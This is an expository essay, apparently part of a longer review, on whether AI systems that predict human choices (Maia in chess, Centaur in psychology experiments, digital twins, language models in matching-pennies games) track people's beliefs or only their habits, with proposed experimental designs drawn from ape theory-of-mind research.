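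A program can win more from some opponents than from others without modeling any of them. A machine that flips a fair coin wins more from someone who often stands her coin on its edge, but it plays the same way against everyone. A program can also change its play without modeling its opponent. Libratus changed during its match by repairing weaknesses in its own strategy, which should help against the next opponent as well as the current one.

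In poker, the tester also has to compare how the program plays the same decision. Different opponents lead it into different situations, so its moves will vary even if its strategy doesn't. She can give it the same cards and the same bets after two different histories of play, and compare how often it calls. Pluribus should call equally often after both, while a program that infers its opponent's type should call more often after a history in which the opponent bluffed a lot.

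A system that does not change its play profitably may still have a model of its opponent. The model may be inaccurate, the system may fail to act on it, or a safe program may still be waiting for the opponent's first clear mistake. A system that does change its play profitably has stored something about the particular player, but that may be very little. Shannon's machine would do so against anyone with strong enough habits, using 16 bits of memory.

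## Systems trained on large records of human decisions

A machine can also predict people it has never played, using records of how other people played. Suppose 70% of people show heads in the first round of matching pennies. A machine with records of thousands of first rounds will show heads to every newcomer and win 70% of the time. Cicero's forecasts in Diplomacy also came mainly from how people in general play.

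Systems trained on millions of recorded decisions do this on a much larger scale. When such a system predicts someone's move, she may feel that it has understood her in particular, even if it has only learned what people like her usually do. Comparing its predictions with a forecast that is the same for everyone like her can show whether it has learned more than that.

### Predicting chess moves from a player's rating

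Strong chess programs such as Stockfish look for the best move, which people often don't play. Maia, a neural network introduced in 2020, instead predicts the move a person would play. Its developers sorted games from the website Lichess by player rating and trained nine versions of Maia, for levels from 1100 to 1900. A player rated 200 points above her opponent should win about 75% of the time. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that each version was trained on about 12 million games.

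Each version of Maia takes a chess position and gives every possible move a probability. Strong chess programs also search ahead through possible replies, but Maia does not. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that searching tends to make predictions of human moves worse.

The usual measure is *move-matching accuracy*, which is how often the system's top choice is the move the person made. Maia's best score is just over 52%. A strong chess program is a fairer baseline than random choice because people often find good moves, while a random pick would rarely match when many positions offer 30 or more legal moves. According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, Maia matches more than 50% of moves by players rated 1100, while Stockfish matches about 35%. The gap shrinks to about five percentage points at higher ratings, where people find the best move more often.

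Each version of Maia predicts best for players near the rating it was trained on, so Maia has learned how weaker players differ from stronger ones. But it makes the same forecast for any two players with the same rating who reach the same position by the same moves. A system can therefore predict half of a stranger's moves with no information about her except her rating.

Newer systems extend this approach. *Maia-2* (2024) uses one model for all skill levels and checks whether its predictions change sensibly from one level to the next. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduces Allie, which also models how long people think and when they resign. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) claims a 25% improvement over Maia. If that means 25% more correct predictions, it would raise an accuracy of 52% to 65%. Scores from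 different papers are hard to compare because accuracy depends on the players' ratings and how many opening moves the test includes.

### What a player's own games add

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a separate model for each of 400 Lichess players who had played at least 20,000 games. For each player, they trained Maia further on 80% of the player's games and tested it on games not used in training. They left out each side's first five moves because players often repeat the same openings.

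The researchers had expected personal models to add little. In fact, these models were four to five percentage points more accurate than the version of Maia closest to the player's rating. The benefit depended on how many games a player had:

| Games by the player | Nearest Maia | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
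| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, the extra training made predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns in those games as if they were the player's habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 20 games can be enough if the model first learns the ways in which many other players differ from each other.

By the 30th move, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the training games, but the personal models still predicted moves more accurately than Maia. Their advantage therefore did not come simply from memorizing positions.

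For a player with 20,000 games, 52.4 of the 56.4 points require no information specific to her, but the other four are enough to identify her. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on 100 games by an unnamed player and picked the best predictor. Using every move, they named the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess. They were still right 55% of the time when they left out the first 30 moves, where openings help most, and 99% of the time when they used only serious mistakes.

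A small advantage is enough because it adds up over many moves. Suppose the 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, and her own model predicts 55% of them correctly while each of the others predicts 50%. Her model then gets about 1,650 right and the others about 1,500 each. If the models' errors are independent, any given other model would match or beat hers by chance about once in 20,000 trials. With 399 other models, hers still comes first about 98% of the time.

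A system can therefore recognise someone reliably while predicting her decisions only slightly better than those of other people at her level. It also does not need an account of her beliefs or plans to recognise her. These personal models are still regularity predictors, fitted to one person's habits instead of a group's.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a similar system for laboratory experiments in psychology, which they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They collected records from 160 experiments and wrote them out in ordinary language. The tasks include choosing between slot machines, remembering items and learning to sort objects into categories. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

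The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original model fixed and trained only a set of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of its size.

Each record covers one person's whole session. When Centaur predicts someone's 50th choice, its input contains the instructions, everything the person has seen so far and their first 49 choices. Binz and colleagues trained it on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur had no choices from a test participant at the start of a session, but it had more of them to use with each prediction.

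The measure was *negative log-likelihood*. To calculate it, take the probability that the system gave to the choice the person actually made, take the natural logarithm, reverse the sign, and average over all choices:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ ln p(actual choice)

Lower is better, and a coin flip between two options scores 0.69. The researchers compared Centaur with Llama before the extra training and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks:

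| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine task with three options, a number absent from training | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the first row, Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

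However, the specialised models were at a disadvantage because Binz and colleagues, who wanted to predict the choices of new participants, fitted one set of parameters for everyone. If one person switches slot machines after every loss and another is more patient, Centaur can adjust its predictions to each person's earlier choices, but a specialised model applies the same learning speed to both. Centaur's lead may therefore come partly from adapting to each person and partly from better information about people in general, and the average scores don't show how much each contributes.

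Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some tasks by itself, using its own earlier choices as the history. In one slot-machine task it earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8. It had no individual to adapt to, so it can only have learned to do this from people in general.

In another simulation, Centaur took the place of participants who guessed what others would choose in economic games. It guessed people's choices correctly 64% of the time and an artificial agent's 35% of the time. The original participants were also more accurate about people. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports the 64% as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments, but it comes from this one task.

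### Removing or replacing the instructions

Because each record includes a person's earlier choices, Centaur might do well just by continuing the patterns in them, as Shannon's machine did. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested this by removing either the task or the earlier choices from the prompt. Centaur beat specialised models even when the prompt contained no task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the researchers removed the earlier choices.

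Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. In one of them, people learn which trees grow well in two gardens. They press I to plant a tree or J to reject it, and then see how many points that choice earned. Liu and Ding altered the prompts in three ways:

| Prompt | What Centaur received | Tasks in which it beat the specialised model |
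|---|---|---|
| No instructions | The trees, choices and points | 4 of 4 |
| Misleading instructions | The same, plus an order always to output J | 4 of 4 |
| Choices only | A list such as J, J, I | 2 of 4 |

Centaur still made its best predictions with the original prompts in every task. Liu and Ding conclude that it doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

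The misleading order is weak evidence for that conclusion. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the order to output J every time. But a reader who learns that someone was told always to press J, and then sees her press I in half of the rounds, should conclude that she is ignoring the order and keep predicting I about half the time. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people, so not always outputting J may be the right response to the record.

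Removing the instructions also leaves a lot of information, since the trees and points reveal most of the task. The choices-only prompt is a better test because it contains only habits. Those habits were enough to beat a specialised model in two tasks, so doing so does not require any use of the task. Centaur may still use the task when the prompt describes it.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, addressed that question with 14 smaller models trained on the same data. Some of them predicted new participants as well as Centaur did. The researchers divided the information in each prompt into four parts:

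P(next choice | I, S, F, C)

I stands for the instructions, S for what the person has seen, including the present problem, F for the results of her past choices, and C for those choices. If C were sufficient, a model could predict just as well from C alone.

Across about 30 experiments, Oh and Gobet removed different parts of the prompt. In the most informative condition, they replaced the details of S and F with generic placeholders but kept the layout and all the choices. In the garden task, for example, the prompt still mentioned a tree and a result, but not which tree or how many points. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had learned to use, and their performance fell below chance.

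The result is strong evidence against the idea that these models only continue a sequence of choices. But the 75.7% may overstate how much they rely on the details. A model that only lacked information could assign equal probabilities and score at chance, so a score below chance suggests that the strange prompts also disrupted its predictions.

Centaur's developers have not settled the dispute. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no response when it published. A later paper by Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, reports that Centaur predicted people better in tasks outside its training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. That makes simple memorisation less likely, but they don't present it as a reply, and it doesn't show which parts of the prompt Centaur used.

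Another objection would hold even if Centaur used every part of the prompt. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably do well on any data with enough statistical regularity. That is not a defect for someone who only wants good forecasts, but it means Centaur's accuracy alone is not evidence that it represents what people believe or want.

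### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of a person would get some of her answers wrong, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor could reach, given this inconsistency. In surveys, researchers often estimate it by asking people the same questions again after a week or two.

Suppose a system predicts 68% of people's answers correctly, and people repeat 80% of their own answers. The system's *normalised accuracy* is its raw accuracy divided by people's agreement with themselves:

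68% / 80% = 85%

By this measure, the system has reached 85% of the attainable score. The correction is reasonable in principle, since a system shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict answers that people don't repeat.

However, a system's accuracy can exceed a person's self-agreement. Suppose a person answers yes to a question with probability 0.9 each time, independently of her earlier answers. She gives the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A system that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 90/82, or about 110%.

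If every question had two answers and people were equally inconsistent on all of them, 80% self-agreement would limit predictive accuracy to about 89%. A raw accuracy of 68% would then be only 77% of the maximum. But people who remember their first answers may repeat them, which makes them look more predictable than they are.

Researchers often can't repeat a decision. A chess player rarely faces the same middlegame position twice, and a participant in a learning experiment has learned something by the second attempt. Oh and Gobet suggest using the accuracy of models trained on large records to estimate the ceiling on prediction. In familiar experiments, their eight most comparable models scored within 0.028 of each other on the log-likelihood measure, although the largest had 23 times as many parameters as the smallest. The models may have captured almost everything predictable, though Oh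 and Gobet note that the training method might be what limited them. In unfamiliar experiments the gap grew to 0.244, so the estimate is unreliable there.

### Digital twins and the group average

In this research, a *digital twin* is a model that uses information about one person to predict how that person would answer questions. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a large social survey as that person would. The twins' raw accuracy was about 69%. Dividing this by the participants' rate of agreement with their own answers, about 81%, gives a normalised accuracy of 85%.

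A predictor can reach a normalised accuracy of 85% while making the same forecast for everyone. Suppose that, on an average question in a yes-or-no survey, 68% of people give the more common answer, and people repeat their own answers 80% of the time when asked again. A predictor that always chooses the more common answer will be right 68% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The same score for a twin therefore doesn't mean that it captures 85% of what there is to know about someone.

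The control is therefore to predict each person from the average of the others, leaving out her own answers, and to measure how much the twin adds:

individual gain = (twin − group) / (self-agreement − group)

Fudenberg and colleagues used a similar measure for coin flips. This one inherits the problems with self-agreement, but it no longer gives credit for what is true of everyone:

| Predictor | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Individual gain |
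|---|---|---|---|
| The group's most common answer | 68% | 85% | 0% |
| A weak twin | 70% | 87.5% | 17% |
| A strong twin | 77% | 96% | 75% |

The weak twin scores almost as high as the strong one on normalised accuracy, but it captures only about a sixth of what distinguishes individuals from the group.

A stricter control uses the average of similar people, such as those of the same age, education and political party. In chess, the version of Maia nearest to a player's rating is a baseline of this kind. Park and colleagues made a related comparison by giving the language model only a few demographic facts about each person. Its normalised accuracy was 71%, so the interviews added 14 points. But a language model's estimate of how a group answers may be wrong, and the group's actual averages could be more accurate.

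Another way to remove the group average is to take one question at a time and correlate the twins' answers with the people's. A predictor that gives everyone the same answer then gets no credit, however common that answer is. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this for 164 outcomes in 19 studies, with twins built from extensive earlier data on each person, and found an average correlation of only about 0.2. The detailed data helped the twins rank people by their answers, but did little to improve predictions of the exact answers.

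Twins can also fail in the opposite way, by matching a population's average while mispredicting many of the individuals in it. If half of a group would answer yes, a system that assigns yes to a random half reproduces the group's average but gets only about half of the individuals right. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) therefore treats predicting individuals and simulating populations as separate tasks.

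Demographic facts seem to add very little once a system has a record of the person's behaviour. For their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a dataset covering 208,021 people, and put before each session's record an interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, and any available clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. The interview's effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to +0.02 standard deviations, depending on the language model. It was also small in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

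One possible reason is that the record already contained the person's earlier choices. After 50 trials, her age may add little to what those choices have shown. Facts about a person might help more on the first trial, when a system has nothing else to distinguish her from the group. *S1CogBench* (2026) treats a complete history, a summary, a few recent choices and no history as different information conditions. Testing the personal details separately in each condition would show when they help, and comparing the scores with the group average would show how much the person's own choices add.

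## Experiments that separate opponent modelling from pattern use

A system can predict a person's choices better than any group average does and still rely only on her habits. To test whether it also represents her beliefs, experimenters need a situation in which the person's habits and beliefs lead to different choices. Psychologists who study apes have argued for decades about how to create such a situation, and some doubt that it is possible.

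### Reading minds or reading behaviour

*Chimpanzee minds* (Povinelli and Vonk, 2003) discusses an experiment in which chimpanzees competed for food. A low-ranking animal and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of an empty room while an experimenter put food in one of two cups between them. The low-ranking chimpanzee saw where the food went and got a head start. It was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not been watching.

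The animal seems to have worked out what its rival knew, but it may instead have followed a rule about behaviour, such as "leave food alone if the dominant was facing it when it went into the cup". In a further test, one dominant watched the food being hidden and a different one then appeared at the door. The rule covers that case too, because the second dominant was not there when the food was hidden.

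Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls can't solve this. Before a chimpanzee can conclude that a rival saw the food, it has to notice something observable, such as which way he was facing, and it could act on that directly. A rule about behaviour would therefore explain any success as well as mind reading would. Philosophers call this the *logical problem*. The rule can be more than a crude reflex. On Povinelli and Vonk's view, chimpanzees are regularity predictors that use abstract categories such as "threat display", which cover many different movements, to predict what usually follows.

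Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, replies that a hypothesis must not only fit the data but also pass a *severe test*, one capable of showing that the hypothesis is false if it is. She thinks the experiments severely tested mind reading but not the rival rules. Her complaint is fair when critics write down the rules after seeing the results. However, if the chimpanzees were following such a rule, the food experiment would still have favoured mind reading.

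### The goggles test

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, had already proposed an experiment in which the two explanations make different predictions:

1. A chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. She can see through one pair but not the other. She never sees anybody else wear them.
2. She learns a game in which someone hides food in one of four containers and two trainers each point at a container. One trainer left the room during the hiding, and she gets the food by following the one who stayed.
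3. In occasional test rounds, both trainers stay in the room, and each wears a different pair of goggles during the hiding.

From a distance, only the colour of the rims distinguishes the goggles, and the experimenter swaps the colours for half the animals. The chimpanzee can't choose between the trainers using a rule about who was present, and she hasn't seen how people behave in red or blue goggles. If she follows the trainer with the see-through pair, she must be using her own experience of wearing them. She can't learn the answer during the test either, because the experimenter rewards either all choices in those rounds or none.

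Povinelli and Vonk accept this kind of test and describe a version with coloured buckets. They require that the cue be arbitrary and that the animal has never seen others act when the cue was present. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, argues that even their own proposal is open to their criticism. She would rather test whether animals look for explanations when someone behaves oddly. Povinelli has since become much less optimistic about experiments. In *Can Comparative Psychology Crack its Toughest Nut?* (2020), he argues that thinking about mental states depends on perceiving behaviour but not the other way round, so perception alone can account for every result so far.

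#### Results with apes

Chimpanzees failed two versions of the test. They did not beg more from a person in a see-through visor than from one in an opaque visor, and they did not follow the first person's gaze more. They did better when competing for food. When chimpanzees tried to steal food in Karg, Schmelz and colleagues' *The goggles experiment* (2015), they preferred food behind a screen they knew was opaque to food behind an identical-looking screen they had seen through.

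Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the goggles test with a test of false beliefs. They showed 47 apes a cloth barrier at close range. Half the apes got a barrier they could see through and half got one they could not, though the two looked the same from further away. The apes then watched a video in which a man saw an object go into one of two boxes and then hid behind the barrier. While he was there, another character moved the object to the second box and then took it away. The man came back and reached towards the middle, and an eye tracker recorded where the apes expected him to search.

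Of the 30 apes that looked at the boxes, the 13 that had learned that the barrier was opaque looked longer at the box where the man would wrongly expect to find the object. The 17 that had seen through the barrier showed no preference. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

Since both groups watched the same video, a rule about the man's movements can't explain why they looked at it differently. Kano and colleagues concede that a more elaborate rule could. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, and expected the man to search wherever he last had a clear line to the object. An ape using this rule would keep track of where the man last saw the object, even if the object had moved since, which is very close to tracking his belief about its location. The rule would not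 cover other false beliefs, such as mistaking one object for another.

The dispute continues. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports that bonobos adjust their pointing to what a partner knows. Tauzin's *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, which uses considerably larger samples, concludes that this ability may be unique to humans.

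Some of this is easier with machines, because an experimenter can clear a program's memory and run the same test a thousand times. But the goggles test depends on the subject never having seen others use the goggles, and a language model has learned from text about blindfolds, curtains, one-way mirrors and probably the goggles test itself.

### Altered false-belief stories

Early tests of theory of mind in language models used new stories modelled on tasks that psychologists give to children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model must say what she thinks is in the bag. By early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could give the right answer, chocolate.

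Tomer Ullman's *Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks* (2023) altered a familiar story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. In his versions, the bag is transparent, Sam can't read, a friend she trusts has told her about the popcorn, or she filled the bag herself. Each change means she should no longer expect chocolate, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she did. Someone who reasons about Sam's beliefs should find these versions no harder, while a system that continues a familiar story would make this mistake. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score.

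Later models did better. Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) matched each false-belief story with three in which the character knows the truth, then added a reversed version of each. A model had to get all eight right to pass. GPT-4 passed 75% of these sets, against 20% for GPT-3.5. Some failures may have had little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues found that models often failed the transparent-bag story because they did not infer that someone who sees the bag will recognise what is inside.

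Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned those answers too. New tests are more informative, and frontier models' low scores on EnactToM's hard questions about beliefs suggest that the difficulty remains. The evidence in a story is also fixed, whereas every move in a game changes what the other player has seen, so a system must keep updating its estimate of her beliefs.

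### Opponents whose beliefs are on record

Xie and colleagues therefore had language models play hide-and-seek against six programs. The game has the payoffs of matching pennies, so the seeker wants the two choices to match and the hider wants them to differ. Three of the programs are the 0-ToM, 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents, which learn from the model's moves. The other three follow simpler rules. For example, *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its move after a win and changes it after a loss.

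Before every round, an experimenter can read the probability that one of these agents assigns to the model choosing each side (its belief) and the agent's own probability of choosing each side. With a human opponent, she would see only the move. Xie and colleagues can therefore compare a forecast of the agent's choice with the true probability instead of the outcome. If the agent has a 70% chance of choosing left, a forecast of 70% has an error of zero, while its Brier score, which is calculated from outcomes, would average 0.21.

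They used three kinds of test:

- In *live play*, the model plays matches of 50 rounds, and its own moves change what the opponent does next. This measures payoff.
- In a *fixed-history test*, the model forecasts moves in a recorded match that its answers can't alter, so different models face identical decisions.
- In an *information intervention*, the experimenters give, withhold or scramble one piece of information about the opponent, to see what the forecasts depend on.

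#### Better play with poor forecasts

Larger models did not play consistently better against the 2-ToM agent, which learned from their moves. As seeker, the 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match, while the 72-billion version lost 13.0. Yet the 72-billion version could exploit a fixed rule almost perfectly: in one role, it scored 48 points out of 50 in every match against win-stay, lose-shift.

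Xie and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 9,600 decisions from recorded matches, each labelled with the move that would have won. Against the 2-ToM agent, its average result as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3 points a match, or from about 18 wins in 50 rounds to 26. As hider, its average rose from −14.4 to −1.2.

Most of this improvement required no knowledge of the opponent. Random play scores about zero against anyone, so a model that loses 13.5 points must be choosing in a way that the agent can predict. Becoming less predictable would account for 13.5 of the 15.8 points gained. The remaining 2.3 could be luck, since a player choosing at random would do at least that well over 20 matches about 8% of the time.

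The forecasts support the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues tested a second version of the model, which they had trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own move. This version also played better after training, and the mean squared error of its forecasts on six recorded ten-round matches fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after. However, a constant forecast of 50% had a lower error, 0.052. The trained model's forecasts were typically 36 percentage points from the true probability, compared with 23 for the constant forecast.

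These forecasts come from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers 0 and 1, so some of the error may be overconfidence. Overconfidence can't explain all of it, because within a match the forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct predictions and moves, made its results even more uneven across opponents. It earned 38 points a match as seeker and 33 as hider against win-stay, lose-shift, about one point or less against the 2-ToM agent, and −9 and −18 against OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In another run, the model's stated forecast, best move and final move agreed more than 99% of the time, but its forecasts were still worse than a constant forecast. A model can therefore choose the move that follows from its forecast even when the forecast is wrong.

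#### Withholding the opponent's description

Xie and colleagues tested whether the model could learn to forecast at all by training it directly on the true probabilities. They gave it the opponent's type and settings along with each history. Its error on new matches fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for a constant forecast.

They then removed the description and tested the model on 60 new matches. The error rose from 0.012 to 0.052, so the typical miss grew from 11 percentage points to 23. The model could predict an opponent it had been told about, but was much worse at working out from the moves what kind of opponent it faced.

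Part of the loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt, since the model's earlier training had always included a description. When the researchers continued its training with the description missing from half the examples, the error without it fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 after the same amount of further training with the description always present. Forecasts improved against the 1-ToM and 2-ToM agents but got worse against 0-ToM, the simplest of the three. Against 2-ToM, they were still not clearly better than a constant forecast.

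#### Supplying true and scrambled beliefs

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, could do the calculations. When Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which an opponent learns, it found the right probability to within 0.001 for 52 of 54 decisions. Without the rules or the opponent's identity, its forecasts had an error of 0.064. When it was also asked to state the opponent's belief, the forecast error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its reports of the belief had an error of 0.027, about twice the error from giving the same value every time.

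The moves contained more information than GPT-5.4 extracted from them. A separate predictor reached an error of 0.019 from the same histories, though it had been trained for this task and GPT-5.4 had not.

The researchers then put the opponent's true belief in GPT-5.4's prompt. The model chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%) when the prompt contained its own estimate of that belief. Its forecasting error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

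To check whether any plausible number in the prompt would have helped, the researchers also gave GPT-5.4 scrambled beliefs, taken from other matches. With these, it lost an average of 0.30 points a round more than with the true beliefs, and about 0.11 more than with its own estimates, so the content of the belief mattered. But using a belief takes only one step, because an opponent who is hiding and expects the model to look left will probably go right. The hard part is inferring the belief, which the researchers had done for the model.

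A trained version of Qwen2.5 shows why the scrambled control is necessary. The model changed its move in 62 of 600 decisions when scrambled beliefs replaced true ones, so the beliefs it was given clearly affected its choices, but its forecasts were not reliably better with the true beliefs.

To follow an opponent for long, a belief tracker has to estimate how fast she learns as well as what she currently expects. Xie and colleagues constructed opponents that held the same expectation in one round but then updated it differently. If two people both expect heads with 60% probability, three tails may change one person's mind and hardly affect the other's.

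#### How far the results go

Several of these tests are small. The 54 decisions come from only six matches, and the researchers ran most of the training only once. They have not tried their best forecasters in live play. The tests with simulated agents also use the agents' beliefs as an exact target, which is not available with human opponents.

Xie and colleagues also note that in a game with two actions, beliefs and simple reactions can lead to the same move, so failures are easier to interpret than successes. A forecast less accurate than a constant one is poor however it was produced, but a good forecast might come from a formula based on recent moves. Devaine and colleagues found that such a formula reproduced most of the choices of agents that model their opponents. Xie and colleagues therefore want future tasks in which opponents look alike on simple measures but respond differently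 to the same new evidence.

### Designs that set habits against beliefs

The choice of opponent limits what any such test can show. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) point out that a win rate reflects a mix of pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck, so they have a language model watch two rock-paper-scissors players and forecast the results. But their players either choose each move at a fixed rate or react to what the other player does. Since neither kind of player has beliefs, even perfect forecasts would show only that the observer had recognised a pattern.

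Four designs can do more, or at least rule something out:

| Design | A regularity predictor | A belief tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Two opponents with the same record but different beliefs | makes the same forecast for both | makes different forecasts |
| New payoffs or new information | continues the old pattern at first | changes its forecast before seeing a new move |
| An opponent who switches strategy | adjusts after the switch | may foresee a switch that she has a reason to make |
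| An opponent who tosses a fair coin | should settle at 50% | should settle at 50% |

#### The same record with different beliefs

If two opponents have identical records of play, no system can distinguish them by their play alone, so the tester has to add some other difference to the record. Suppose a person plays Odd in matching pennies, and the machine has shown heads five times in a row. In one version of the record she saw those coins, and in the other a screen hid them from her. If she saw them, she is more likely to expect heads again and show tails. If she didn't, they can't have changed her expectation. A system that uses only a table of past coins would make the same prediction in both cases, because the table's entries are the same.

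A language model's training text includes descriptions of screens, so a stricter version would use an arbitrary cue, as the goggles test does. During the machine's own rounds, a red border means that it can't see its opponent's coin and a blue border means that it can. No text written before the experiment could explain what the colours mean. Later, the tester tells the machine which colour the person had on her screen.

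#### New payoffs or information

If the tester gives the opponent a tip about the machine's next coin, or gives the machine a bonus that favours heads, a system that tracks the opponent's beliefs should change its forecast. Only the first decision after the change counts, because a system that tabulates past choices can start learning the new pattern as soon as the person reacts, so the tester needs many short sessions instead of one long one. If the forecast moves in the right direction in nine out of ten sessions, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is about 1%. The sessions have to differ in substance, because a language model given the same prompt ten times may repeat one lucky answer.

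A forecast can also move in the right direction for the wrong reason, so the tester can add three kinds of session. If the tip never reaches the person, or is about a different machine, the forecast should stay where it was. If the tip goes to someone who wants the coins to match, the forecast should move the other way.

#### A switch of strategy

How quickly a predictor recovers after a player switches strategy mostly measures its memory. Predictors that don't represent the player's beliefs at all can recover at very different speeds. Suppose a player shows heads 80% of the time for 40 rounds and then 20% of the time. A predictor that counts every round needs about 40 more before its forecast falls to 50%, while one that counts only the last ten needs about five. A program that knows both styles of play, and allows a 5% chance of a switch each round, would lean towards tails after seeing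 two tails in a row.

Forecasting a player's switch before it happens is better evidence of opponent modelling. A player who has lost eight of the last ten rounds by showing heads may conclude that the machine has detected her habit and change to tails. Her own record contains no earlier switch of this kind, so the system could not have learned it from her play alone. But a system trained on many people's games may have learned that losing players switch, so the fair baseline is a pattern predictor trained on the same games.

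#### A random opponent

An opponent who chooses by tossing a fair coin is useful as a control, but can't reveal a model of beliefs, because every strategy breaks even against her on average. A system that keeps forecasting 70% is relying on patterns that don't exist, and its Brier score is 0.29, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The tester can also tell the system in advance that the opponent will toss a coin, and then give her a tip. The tip shouldn't change the forecast. If it does, the system is responding to the words of the tip without taking into account how she chooses.

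#### How large the rival table must be

A system could still rely on behavioural rules in any of these experiments. If a developer trained it on thousands of tips, it would learn "if she heard heads, forecast tails" as another rule. But it would need more rules for each new way of changing someone's beliefs.

Four things, for example, could lead the person to expect heads: a run of heads, a tip from a friend, a look at the machine's code, or a bonus that favours heads. Her expectation could in turn affect four things: the coin she shows, the amount she bets, the price she would pay to see the machine's coin early, and her surprise at tails. A system that uses a lookup table needs an entry for each of the 16 combinations of cause and effect. A system with a single estimate of what she expects needs only eight links, four into the estimate and four out of it. Once it has learned each link,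 it can predict combinations that were not in its data.

Heyes proposes a small version of this, which she calls *triangulation*. An animal learns to use one set of cues to tell someone who knows from someone who doesn't, and is then tested with a new set of cues that mark the same distinction. Povinelli and Vonk accept that mental states would be the simpler explanation for some imaginable results, but say that the data on chimpanzees are nothing like that. A tester could train a machine on some of the 16 combinations and test it on the rest to collect the kind of results they imagine.

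### Whether competence implies a model

A mathematical result suggests that broad success alone might be enough to show that an agent has a model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a model as the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the agent's action. Their proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices.

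In simplified form, suppose that pressing a button shows heads 60% of the time, and the agent will press it 100 times. A tester offers it a choice of two goals, to get at most k heads or to get more than k. An agent that picks the goal it is more likely to achieve will choose "more than k" for every k up to 59, and "at most k" from 60 onwards. The tester can infer the 60% from the point where it switches. Even if the agent is only guaranteed to achieve half the best possible success rate, the switch must still fall between 58 and 62.

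The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and reachable from each other, and with rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent can handle goals that take many steps. Richens and colleagues show that the result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. A machine that treats each round of matching pennies separately is such an agent, since it only has to determine whether heads or tails is more likely.

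Other players fit these assumptions badly because an opponent's beliefs are hidden, and as she learns, she chooses differently in the same visible situation. The result does apply to an opponent who reacts in a fixed way to the last few coins, if the agent can achieve enough goals that depend on her reactions. But the model that the proof recovers is then a table of how often she shows heads in each situation, which is what a regularity predictor has.

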